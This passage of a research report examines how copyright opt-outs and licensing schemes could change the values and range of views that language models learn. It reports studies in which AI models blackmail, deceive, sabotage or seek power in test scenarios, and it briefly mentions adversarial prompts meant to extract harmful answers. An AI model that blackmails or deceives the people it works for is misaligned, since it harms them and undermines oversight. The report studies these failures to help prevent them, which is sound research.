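Fiction may not help, either. Tice and colleagues tried two collections of stories, one of which consisted of out-of-copyright novels rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a cheerful AI companion. Both worked much worse than documents that directly described how an AI behaved in a dangerous situation. The rewritten novels contained 881 million tokens, about sixty times as many as the 14 million tokens of stories that noticeably improved Claude in one of Anthropic's experiments. Tice and colleagues suggest that the novels may have worked poorly because most of their text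 is plot and scenery. Another possibility is that the models were too small to apply a lesson from a novel to a question about shutting down an AI.

Losing some fiction could even improve a model's behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that Claude learned to expect bad behaviour from AI characters largely through science fiction. In Tice's experiment, removing nearly all discussion of AI reduced bad choices after post-training from 34% to 28%. If novelists and newspapers withdrew their work, the training data would lose many stories about computers that kill people. A corpus of old books would contain few AI characters, though some of the first, the robots in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), wipe out nearly all of humanity.

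None of these experiments removed ordinary novels or newspapers, which are mostly about people. The nearest evidence on journalism is that Fan and colleagues' models became worse at rejecting false claims when trained without the refused text, but this tests factual judgement. Losing novels and newspapers would probably make little difference to whether a model blackmails someone, because developers now write their own material about that. It might matter more for dilemmas that no developer has thought of, such as how three siblings should share the care of a father with dementia. The effect could go either way, and nobody has measured it.

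### Losing hostile and fringe text

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* that removing abusive text from training data can make a model behave worse, because a model that has rarely seen abuse represents it less distinctly, which makes abusive output harder to suppress.

Their argument depends on how a model stores concepts. Researchers can often find a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a concept, such as toxicity. A model has more concepts than dimensions to store them in, so some directions have to overlap. Li and colleagues measure the overlap for a concept *i* like this:

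entanglement of *i* = the largest value of |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ| over all other concepts *j*

Here *v*ᵢ and *v*ⱼ are directions of length one. The result is 0 if the concept is at right angles to all the others, and 1 if it shares a line with one of them. If toxicity has an entanglement of 0.8 with bluntness, pushing the model's activity one unit away from toxicity would also change its bluntness by 0.8 units, so an attempt to stop insults could make its advice vague.

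To test whether rare concepts overlap more, the researchers trained a tiny model with only four dimensions on twelve repeating sequences, and made some rarer than others. The rare sequences were more entangled, but as their share of the data grew, their entanglement fell towards that of the common sequences, about 0.8.

Then they trained models with about 1 billion parameters on roughly 20 billion tokens of clean web text plus different amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They tried several ways to make the models less toxic. The table gives average toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on prompts that included hostile remarks about minorities and disabled people.

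| Attempt to reduce toxicity | Clean text only | With 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference optimisation | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Steering shifts the model's internal activity away from toxicity as it writes. The 4chan text made the untreated model more toxic, but every method then worked better on it. For this small model, the benefit peaked at around 10% 4chan text, and above that, toxicity under steering began to rise again.

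The result for weak steering is the most convincing, because weak steering hardly affected how well the models predicted ordinary text. Strong steering damaged that ability more in the model whose training data included 4chan. The researchers also used 200 adversarial prompts to try to get harmful answers from both models. With strong steering, 46% of the prompts worked on the clean model and 38.5% worked on the 4chan model. That difference is only 15 prompts and might be due to chance.

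Some evidence suggests that removing text can help. In Tice's experiment, models trained on text about well-behaved AI made bad choices 7% of the time after post-training if the researchers had also removed the ordinary text about AI, and 9% if they hadn't. Tice and colleagues also cite work showing that removing technical text about a dangerous subject can leave a model deeply ignorant of it. That is useful when the knowledge itself is dangerous, as with instructions for making a weapon, but there is no similar advantage in a model being unable to recognise an insult.

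Opt-outs probably wouldn't remove much hostile text. Misinformation sites rarely disallow AI crawlers in robots.txt, so opt-outs would tend to increase fringe text's share of training data. Based on Li's results, a small increase could make a model easier to correct, though misinformation written like a news report may not teach a model much about abuse.

A corpus made only of licensed archives, official documents and research papers would contain little abuse, since publishers edit most of it out. A model trained on it would probably be worse at recognising hostility. One remedy is to label the text that remains. Li and colleagues tested two earlier methods that mark passages as toxic or harmless during pretraining. These reduced the toxicity score to about 19 and 22, but they barely helped on a second set of prompts.

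Developers' own filters, such as the one the Apertus team used to discard its most toxic documents, may matter more than either kind of licensing rule.

### Speaking for unfamiliar users

Suppose a Jehovah's Witness asks a chatbot to help him write to his surgeon, explaining why he will refuse a blood transfusion. The model has to state his beliefs as he would, whatever its default opinion of them. If it has learned about his religion mainly from critics and court reports, it may argue with him or write a letter he would be embarrassed to sign. The developer wouldn't notice this problem without testing the model with such a user.

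No study has tested whether losing a group's text causes this failure. Li's tiny model provides a possible mechanism. If scarce sequences overlap with others, a model might mix the views of a small denomination with those of a larger one, and a prompt for the first would partly produce the second. But Li's model learned only twelve artificial sequences, so the result may not apply to something as complex as a religion.

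The animal experiment gives some reason for optimism. Brazilek and Tidmarsh's training documents never mentioned humans, yet the resulting model showed more compassion for humans than a copy trained on documents about urban density, and this difference persisted after ordinary instruction training. A model can therefore extend a value it learned in one context to beings who were missing from the text. But a compassionate model may still not know what people think, and it could write the Jehovah's Witness a sympathetic letter that gets his reasons wrong.

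The extra training that helped Dierking and colleagues' models take an opposing view might repair some of this, but it worked because those models had already learned both views. If a community's own writing is no longer in the corpus and outsiders have written little about the community, a model may not have learned its views well enough for extra training to restore them.

A few refusals would hardly matter for large religions and major political parties, because so much text exists for them. For small communities, refusals would probably be harmful. A model that had never read a violent movement's propaganda would be worse at imitating it, which might be welcome, but Li's results suggest that the model could also be worse at recognising it.

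The robustness tests in these experiments would mostly miss this kind of failure. They cover blackmail, sabotage and deception, which nearly every moral tradition condemns, so a model with a narrow view of humanity could pass them all.

### Whether post-training and written principles matter more

Many developers would reply that they decide how a model behaves, and that the corpus is only raw material. On this view, a newspaper missing from the corpus matters little as long as the developer's principles are good and the training is thorough. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes itself as the final authority on the company's vision for Claude and says its content "directly shapes Claude's behavior", though it adds that Claude may not always live up to that vision.

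There is strong evidence for this. The advice conversations that nearly eliminated misbehaviour in Anthropic's tests contained only 3 million tokens, and the researchers used them on a model whose pretraining was already finished. The results of *Alignment Pretraining* also leave room for better post-training. Most of the safety examples in that experiment were about refusing dangerous or abusive requests, but the test was about AI systems seeking power or deceiving people. OLMo 2, an ordinary open model of similar size, made bad choices in only 8% of the same scenarios, slightly fewer than the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI. The two models differ in too many ways for a fair comparison, but OLMo 2's result shows that a developer can get a low score without adding such documents.

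OpenAI has reported broad improvements from reinforcement learning that rewards traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results with one of the company's open models, including better behaviour in subjects the training had left out. The effects were much weaker with other models. They suspect that their training examples weren't good enough for those models, and that newer models had less room to improve.

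Anthropic's own researchers are less confident that post-training is enough. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. For example, Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios similar to the blackmail test, and it almost entirely stopped blackmailing people. But Kutasov and colleagues found that in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had learned from the constitution documents and advice instead.

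The corpus also affects post-training. Developers often use a *reward model*, a language model that scores answers so that another model can learn from the scores. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models keep value biases from their base models, even when the researchers varied the source and amount of preference data. In the formula for preference optimisation, the corpus can therefore affect both the odds before training and *g*, the difference in reward. A company might write careful principles but apply them through a reward model whose base model was trained on a narrow range of text. Anthropic had a related problem when it used its reward model to choose training examples for the blackmail experiments. Those examples worked even worse than the ones that had reduced misbehaviour only to 15%, apparently because the reward model was poor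 at recognising good behaviour in that setting.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because written principles can work by becoming part of the training text. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude learned the constitution better from documents that resembled pretraining text than from conversations about it. This is evidence that the training text matters for alignment, but it also makes licensing less important, because the most useful text was a few million tokens that Anthropic could generate itself.

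That works for problems a company knows about. Anthropic did not need a newspaper archive to decide that blackmail is wrong. It is much harder to decide how a chatbot should advise a Māori family that disagrees about where to bury a relative, and a developer that lacks writing from the family's community may not know what the disagreement is about.

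## Ways to keep a wide range of values when permission is required

Developers that honour refusals and pay for text can try to make up for the views they lose. They can give more weight to the text that remains, buy text from many small owners at once, use library collections, or ask a broad sample of people to help shape the finished model. Governments can also make developers disclose what they trained on. Most of these methods are already used somewhere, but usually to get writers paid or to raise test scores, so there is little evidence about how they affect a model's values.

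### Giving scarce text more weight

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti suggest that developers could work out which kinds of website refuse crawlers, then adjust their sampling to keep the corpus representative. They did not test the idea. A developer could do it alone, without asking anyone. If a fraction *a* of a group's text is still available, the group gets its old share back when:

average number of times to use each remaining text = 1 ÷ *a*

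Take 30 billion tokens of news, split equally between three kinds of outlet, and remove every outlet that blocks GPTBot, using the rates for each political leaning:

| Outlets | Tokens before | Tokens left | Times to use each text | Tokens in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 10 billion | 4.20 billion | 2.38 | 10 billion |
| Left-leaning | 10 billion | 8.04 billion | 1.24 | 10 billion |
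| Right-leaning | 10 billion | 9.59 billion | 1.04 | 10 billion |

The developer could also balance the groups by cutting the left-leaning and right-leaning text to 4.2 billion tokens each, but that would throw away nearly half of the text it still has.

Repetition costs surprisingly little at first. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff and colleagues estimated in 2023 how much new text repeated text is worth:

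value = *U* × (1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−*R* ÷ 15.4)))

Here *U* is the amount of distinct text and *R* is the number of times training repeats it after the first pass. By this formula, using the neutral text 2.38 times is equivalent to about 9.7 billion tokens of new text, so almost nothing is lost. Using a text 40 times is equivalent to only about 15 times its length in new text. The researchers repeated whole corpora, not one source within a mix, and measured how well models predicted text, not what opinions they expressed.

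The worse problem is that the remaining outlets may not resemble the ones that left. Suppose national newspapers supplied 6 billion of the neutral tokens and local newspapers supplied 4 billion, and that 80% of the national text and 25% of the local text is now off limits. That leaves 1.2 billion national and 3 billion local tokens, which matches the total in the table. Reweighting brings neutral news back to a third of the collection, but national papers now make up 29% of that news, down from 60%. The developer could correct this by weighting the two kinds of newspaper separately and using each national article five times, but not if every national paper had refused.

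The correction also depends on the labels. Under the audience-based rates, the middle group loses 18.5% of its text rather than 58%. If refusals followed those rates, the weights in the table would overcorrect, and neutral text would make up 48% of the collection.

Training repeatedly on the few newspapers that still give a developer access also increases its risk of infringing their copyright under the Munich ruling, because repetition makes memorisation more likely.

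Finally, somebody has to choose the target proportions. The corpus wasn't representative before websites started refusing permission, so restoring the old proportions would also restore the old imbalances. Any other target requires the developer's staff to decide how much of the corpus should represent each outlook.

### Licensing many owners at once

Under a *collective licence*, an organisation sells permission to use many owners' work through a single contract. This addresses the main reason developers ignore small publishers, which is that a separate contract with each one costs more than its text is worth.

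Britain is trying a voluntary version. In March 2026, Publishers' Licensing Services (PLS), a nonprofit, invited publishers of any size to supply text to an online store that AI companies can use for a fee. *New AI licensing scheme to help smaller publishers strike deals with platforms* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that the Copyright Licensing Agency (CLA), which built the store, had already begun early talks with AI companies. PLS's chief executive thinks the scheme's main attraction will be niche material that developers would struggle to collect from many separate owners. If he is right, the scheme would supply the sort of text that direct deals leave out. CLA says the licence covers training, fine-tuning and live access, and complements direct deals.

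Books+Publishing's *More than 250 UK publishers opt in to collective AI licensing scheme* shows that many publishers are willing to license their work for AI. But a voluntary scheme covers only owners who have heard of it and have time to join. Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training* argues that small and independent creators often lack both the knowledge and the staff to do so, and cites a 2025 survey of EU governments that found collective AI licensing was still rare. People who write on forums or personal blogs have no publisher to join for them.

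#### Norway's extended licence

Under *extended* collective licensing, the law can let an organisation that represents enough owners in a field also license the works of owners who never joined, unless they object.

Norway has gone furthest in using this approach for AI training. In December 2025, its National Library signed a contract with Kopinor, which licenses copying on behalf of Norwegian writers and publishers. Kopinor's *Agreement on the use of copyright-protected material* (2026) sets a fee of 45 million kroner a year, between $4 million and $5 million, for training Norwegian language models on newspapers. If the Norwegian Industrial Property Office approves Kopinor as representative, the licence will also cover newspaper text by people Kopinor does not represent.

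The contract has an unusual safeguard that lets the library end or renegotiate it if too many owners withdraw their work from future training, which they may do at any time. The library agreed to the deal on the understanding that the remaining work would be representative "in terms of volume, language, genre, and time period". Political outlook is not on the list, so the library would have no clear grounds to complain if every conservative newspaper withdrew and the other proportions stayed the same.

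The licence also excludes magazines, weeklies and the specialist press, where much of a country's writing about family life, hobbies and work appears. It excludes books too, although authors' unions are among the groups Kopinor signed for. The library cannot pass the training text to anyone else without the owners' agreement, so an American company could build on the finished models but could not add the newspapers to its own corpus.

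The library released its first models on 10 August 2026. Digi.no's *Første språkmodeller trent på norske aviser* reports that it used copyrighted newspaper text to pretrain and fine-tune them for the two written forms of Norwegian. Mímir, an earlier project at the library, found that newspapers and books improved models' scores on Norwegian tests, though fiction may have lowered them. Those tests do not show whether the models express a wider range of Norwegian opinion.

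This arrangement depends on public money. In *Halvgjort er ikke velgjort, Lubna!* (2026), Kopinor asked in October how the government could abruptly stop its most important AI project for Norwegian language and society. Kopinor has a financial interest, since the project pays its members. If the contract ends, models that the library has already shared can stay in use, but they will gradually become out of date about what Norwegians think.

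The library, a public body, also decides which of the licensed publications go into each model. That is a modest risk in Norway, but a government that wanted to control the press could use the same design to choose which newspapers its country's AI is trained on.

#### Why the rest of Europe cannot simply copy it

EU member states can pass extended collective licensing laws, but these cannot override the exception that lets developers mine text for free unless the owner objects. Owners therefore have to opt out of the exception before a collective licence can earn them anything, and opt out again if they want to refuse the licence too.

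*First extended collective licence approval for text and data mining* (Foged, 2026) reports that Denmark's culture ministry approved such a scheme in December 2025, after several large copyright owners and trade bodies had opted out or urged their members to. The scheme covers AI tools that schools, institutions and companies use internally, so it has little effect on the training of general-purpose models. Finland's collecting society added a similar extension to its copying licences in January 2026. *Licensing works for AI* (Viveca Still, 2026) questions whether Nordic organisations may sell licences for uses that copyright exceptions already allow.

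Spain drafted an extended licence for AI training in November 2024 and withdrew it two months later, after authors' organisations objected. The draft gave developers ten working days to stop using the work of anyone who opted out, but Wolters Kluwer notes that it did not explain how to do this with a model already on the market. Norway avoided this problem by applying opt-outs only to future training.

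A national licence covers only one country. A developer training on forty languages would need dozens of these licences and would probably start with the largest markets.

#### Compulsory licences

Peukert favours going further, with a licence set by law and open to every developer. A public authority or collecting body would run it, and a board would periodically revise the fee using evidence about how much different kinds of text improve models. Larger AI firms would pay more. Because every developer would get the same text, small ones would no longer be limited to free text. Peukert discloses that he belongs to two German collecting societies, which would stand to gain.

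Such a licence would keep more text in the corpus than any voluntary scheme because, as with India's proposal, nobody could refuse. The lack of a right to refuse is also the main objection to it. Wolters Kluwer doubts that a licence broad enough to be useful to developers would pass the three-step test in international copyright law, partly because authors could claim payment but could not exclude uses they find objectionable. Communities that write their own licences would lose the control those licences give them.

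The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research centre that opposes licensing at the training stage, told the British government that if developers can easily use only text that someone is able to sell, models will lean towards "commercially dominant viewpoints". ICLE would let developers train freely and give creators stronger rights against answers that closely resemble their work. This would preserve about as much variety in the corpus as a broad fair use ruling would, but people who want to be left out would lose the same control.

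#### How the money is divided

A blanket fee, like India's proposal, gives developers no reason to drop obscure sources. How an organisation divides the fee affects who can afford to keep writing.

Ideally each writer would earn according to how much their work contributed to a model. Euronews (2025) reports that the Swedish music society STIM requires software that traces AI-generated songs back to the works behind them. Tracing is much harder for text. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (Wührl, Ruckdeschel et al., 2026) describes the problem as still largely unsolved, partly because commercial developers do not disclose their training data. It adds that blanket licences could support some kinds of payment without fine-grained tracing. CLA already does this for photocopying. It cannot know exactly who owns each extract, so it shares the income among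 all the relevant owners.

Rough rules for dividing a licensing fund can have very different results. A $10 million fund might have two members, a national publisher with a million articles and a small-language weekly with 10,000. If the fund paid by the number of articles, the weekly would get about $99,000. If it paid by use, and one use in 10,000 involved the weekly, the weekly would get $1,000. The collective scheme that Yahoo joined in November pays by use. According to Sara Guaglione's report for Digiday, Yahoo pays a blanket fee tied to revenue, and each publisher's share depends on how much of its content Yahoo uses and whether Yahoo credits it.

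In Norway, some of the money is reaching writers. Digi.no's *Rekordutbetaling til norske forfattere og utgivere* reports that Kopinor included the 45 million kroner in its September payout. *Historisk KI-avtale gir norske journalister flere tusen på konto før jul* (Greger, 2026) reports that journalists at the newspapers involved could each receive up to about 10,000 kroner before Christmas, which is a pleasant bonus but not enough to keep a local newspaper open.

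### Collections built by libraries

Libraries have text that crawlers can't reach, and they chose it for reasons other than whether it sells online. In June 2025, Harvard's law library released *Institutional Books*, a collection of 983,004 out-of-copyright volumes that Google had scanned from Harvard's shelves. It contains about 242 billion tokens in more than 250 languages, though European languages dominate. Microsoft and OpenAI helped fund the work.

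That is a little under 3% of the text that Olmo 3's developers could choose from, which is a lot for a single source. The collection can improve models' knowledge of history, law and older literature. It does little to represent living communities, because most of the books are from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries and reflect what one rich American university thought worth buying. Developers may also use such books sparingly, as the Common Pile team did.

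In many countries, publishers must give the national library a copy of everything they publish, so it holds village newspapers and small-press poetry as well as bestsellers. But it usually lacks permission to let anyone train AI models on recent work. Norway's contract provides that permission for newspapers. It seems the most promising model in this section for a small language, because the library already has the text and one licence covers works from thousands of copyright owners. The same approach could cover magazines and books if governments paid for it. It would still miss most casual writing, which is rarely published.

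### Whether EU disclosures would reveal a skew

None of these remedies is easy to check from outside. The EU's AI Act requires companies to summarize their training data using a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025. Companies must list the main public datasets and the top 10% of domain names by amount of text collected, though smaller companies can list fewer domains.

AIAL found no such lists in the first summaries, and even a complete one would not be enough to detect a skew in viewpoint:

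- It would have no amounts beside the names. The template lets a developer report the total size of its text in very wide bands, one of which runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens.
- It would describe what the developer collected, before filters removed some of it and repetition multiplied the rest. A developer that reweighted its news as in the example above would publish the same list as one that had not.
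- It would omit licensed archives. The template asks whether a developer has signed licences and for what type of content, but not with whom.

A list could still help people find which sources are missing. If it included no Tamil news site, Tamil publishers would have good reason to ask why. But it would leave out the bottom 90% of domains, where most small communities write.

A developer could reveal much more without naming any site by publishing what share of the tokens its model was actually trained on came from each language, type of source and year. Because results for political leaning depend on the choice of labels, it could let independent researchers classify a random sample of the text. In March 2026 the European Parliament asked for full transparency, and for courts to presume infringement when a developer fails to provide it. Parliament mainly wants copyright owners to get paid,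 but the same records would let researchers measure which outlooks had gone missing.

### Asking a broad sample of people

Developers can also leave the corpus unchanged and correct the model afterwards. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for an AI model. The sample roughly matched the population by age, sex, income and region. The organisers kept the rules that drew support in both main opinion groups, turned them into a constitution and trained a small version of Claude on it.

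In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues compared this model with one trained on Anthropic's own principles. The public's version showed less social bias on a standard test and did equally well at language and mathematics. The two had similar political leanings on a test based on opinion surveys, perhaps because the organisers had set aside the statements on which the public was divided.

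Meta's *Community Alignment* dataset is designed to record disagreements in people's preferences. Zhang, Milli and colleagues first surveyed 15,000 people in Brazil, France, India, Italy and the United States, and found that their preferences varied far more than the answers of 21 leading models. The usual method, in which people choose between two answers from the same model, can miss this variation because both answers may express the same outlook. The researchers therefore had a model write sets of deliberately contrasting answers, and collected almost 200,000 comparisons from people in the five countries.

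A model trained on preferences from a broad sample of people may not reflect their range of values. Suppose 55% of people prefer one answer and 45% another. A standard reward model turns that split into a reward difference of ln(0.55 ÷ 0.45), or about 0.2. Under the formula for preference optimisation, if the base model starts out undecided and training multiplies that difference by 10, the finished model gives the majority's answer 88% of the time. If training multiplies it by 20, the figure rises to 98%. To preserve the split, the developer has to train the model to reproduce the proportions, or keep each group's preferences separate and let users choose.

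Small communities can also be nearly absent from the sample itself. A religion that 0.5% of Americans belong to would have about five members among 1,000 participants, too few to show what its members disagree about.

People can choose only among answers that a model is able to write. If the model has not learned how Sámi reindeer herders settle grazing disputes, it may produce four contrasting answers that are all wrong, and a herder's vote for the least bad one will not teach it the custom. She could teach it by writing the answer herself, but the developer would then be collecting new text and would need her permission.

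### What each proposal could improve

The table uses the three meanings of representation introduced at the start of the report. Only some of the entries for public input are based on direct tests. The others are inferred from how each method works.

| Proposal | Default opinions | Range of views on request | Knowledge of communities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | Small change, which post-training could hide | Some gain for groups with text left | No new knowledge |
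| Collective licensing | Little direct effect | Gain where members' writing is new to the model | Large gain for small publishers' subjects |
| Old library books | Little effect if used sparingly | Mostly past outlooks | History, law and literature |
| Licensed library collections | Little direct effect | Gain for small languages | Large gain, mostly from published writing |
| EU summaries | None directly | None directly | Could expose some gaps |
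| Public input after pretraining | Largest effect | Gain if training preserves disagreement | Almost none |

Public input is the cheapest option for a company worried about its chatbot's politics, and the company may never need to change its training data. A community that chatbots describe wrongly needs its own writing in the training data, on terms it accepts. None of these schemes includes people who write only in group chats, comment threads and letters to relatives. A developer would have to ask these people directly and pay them to write or record something new.
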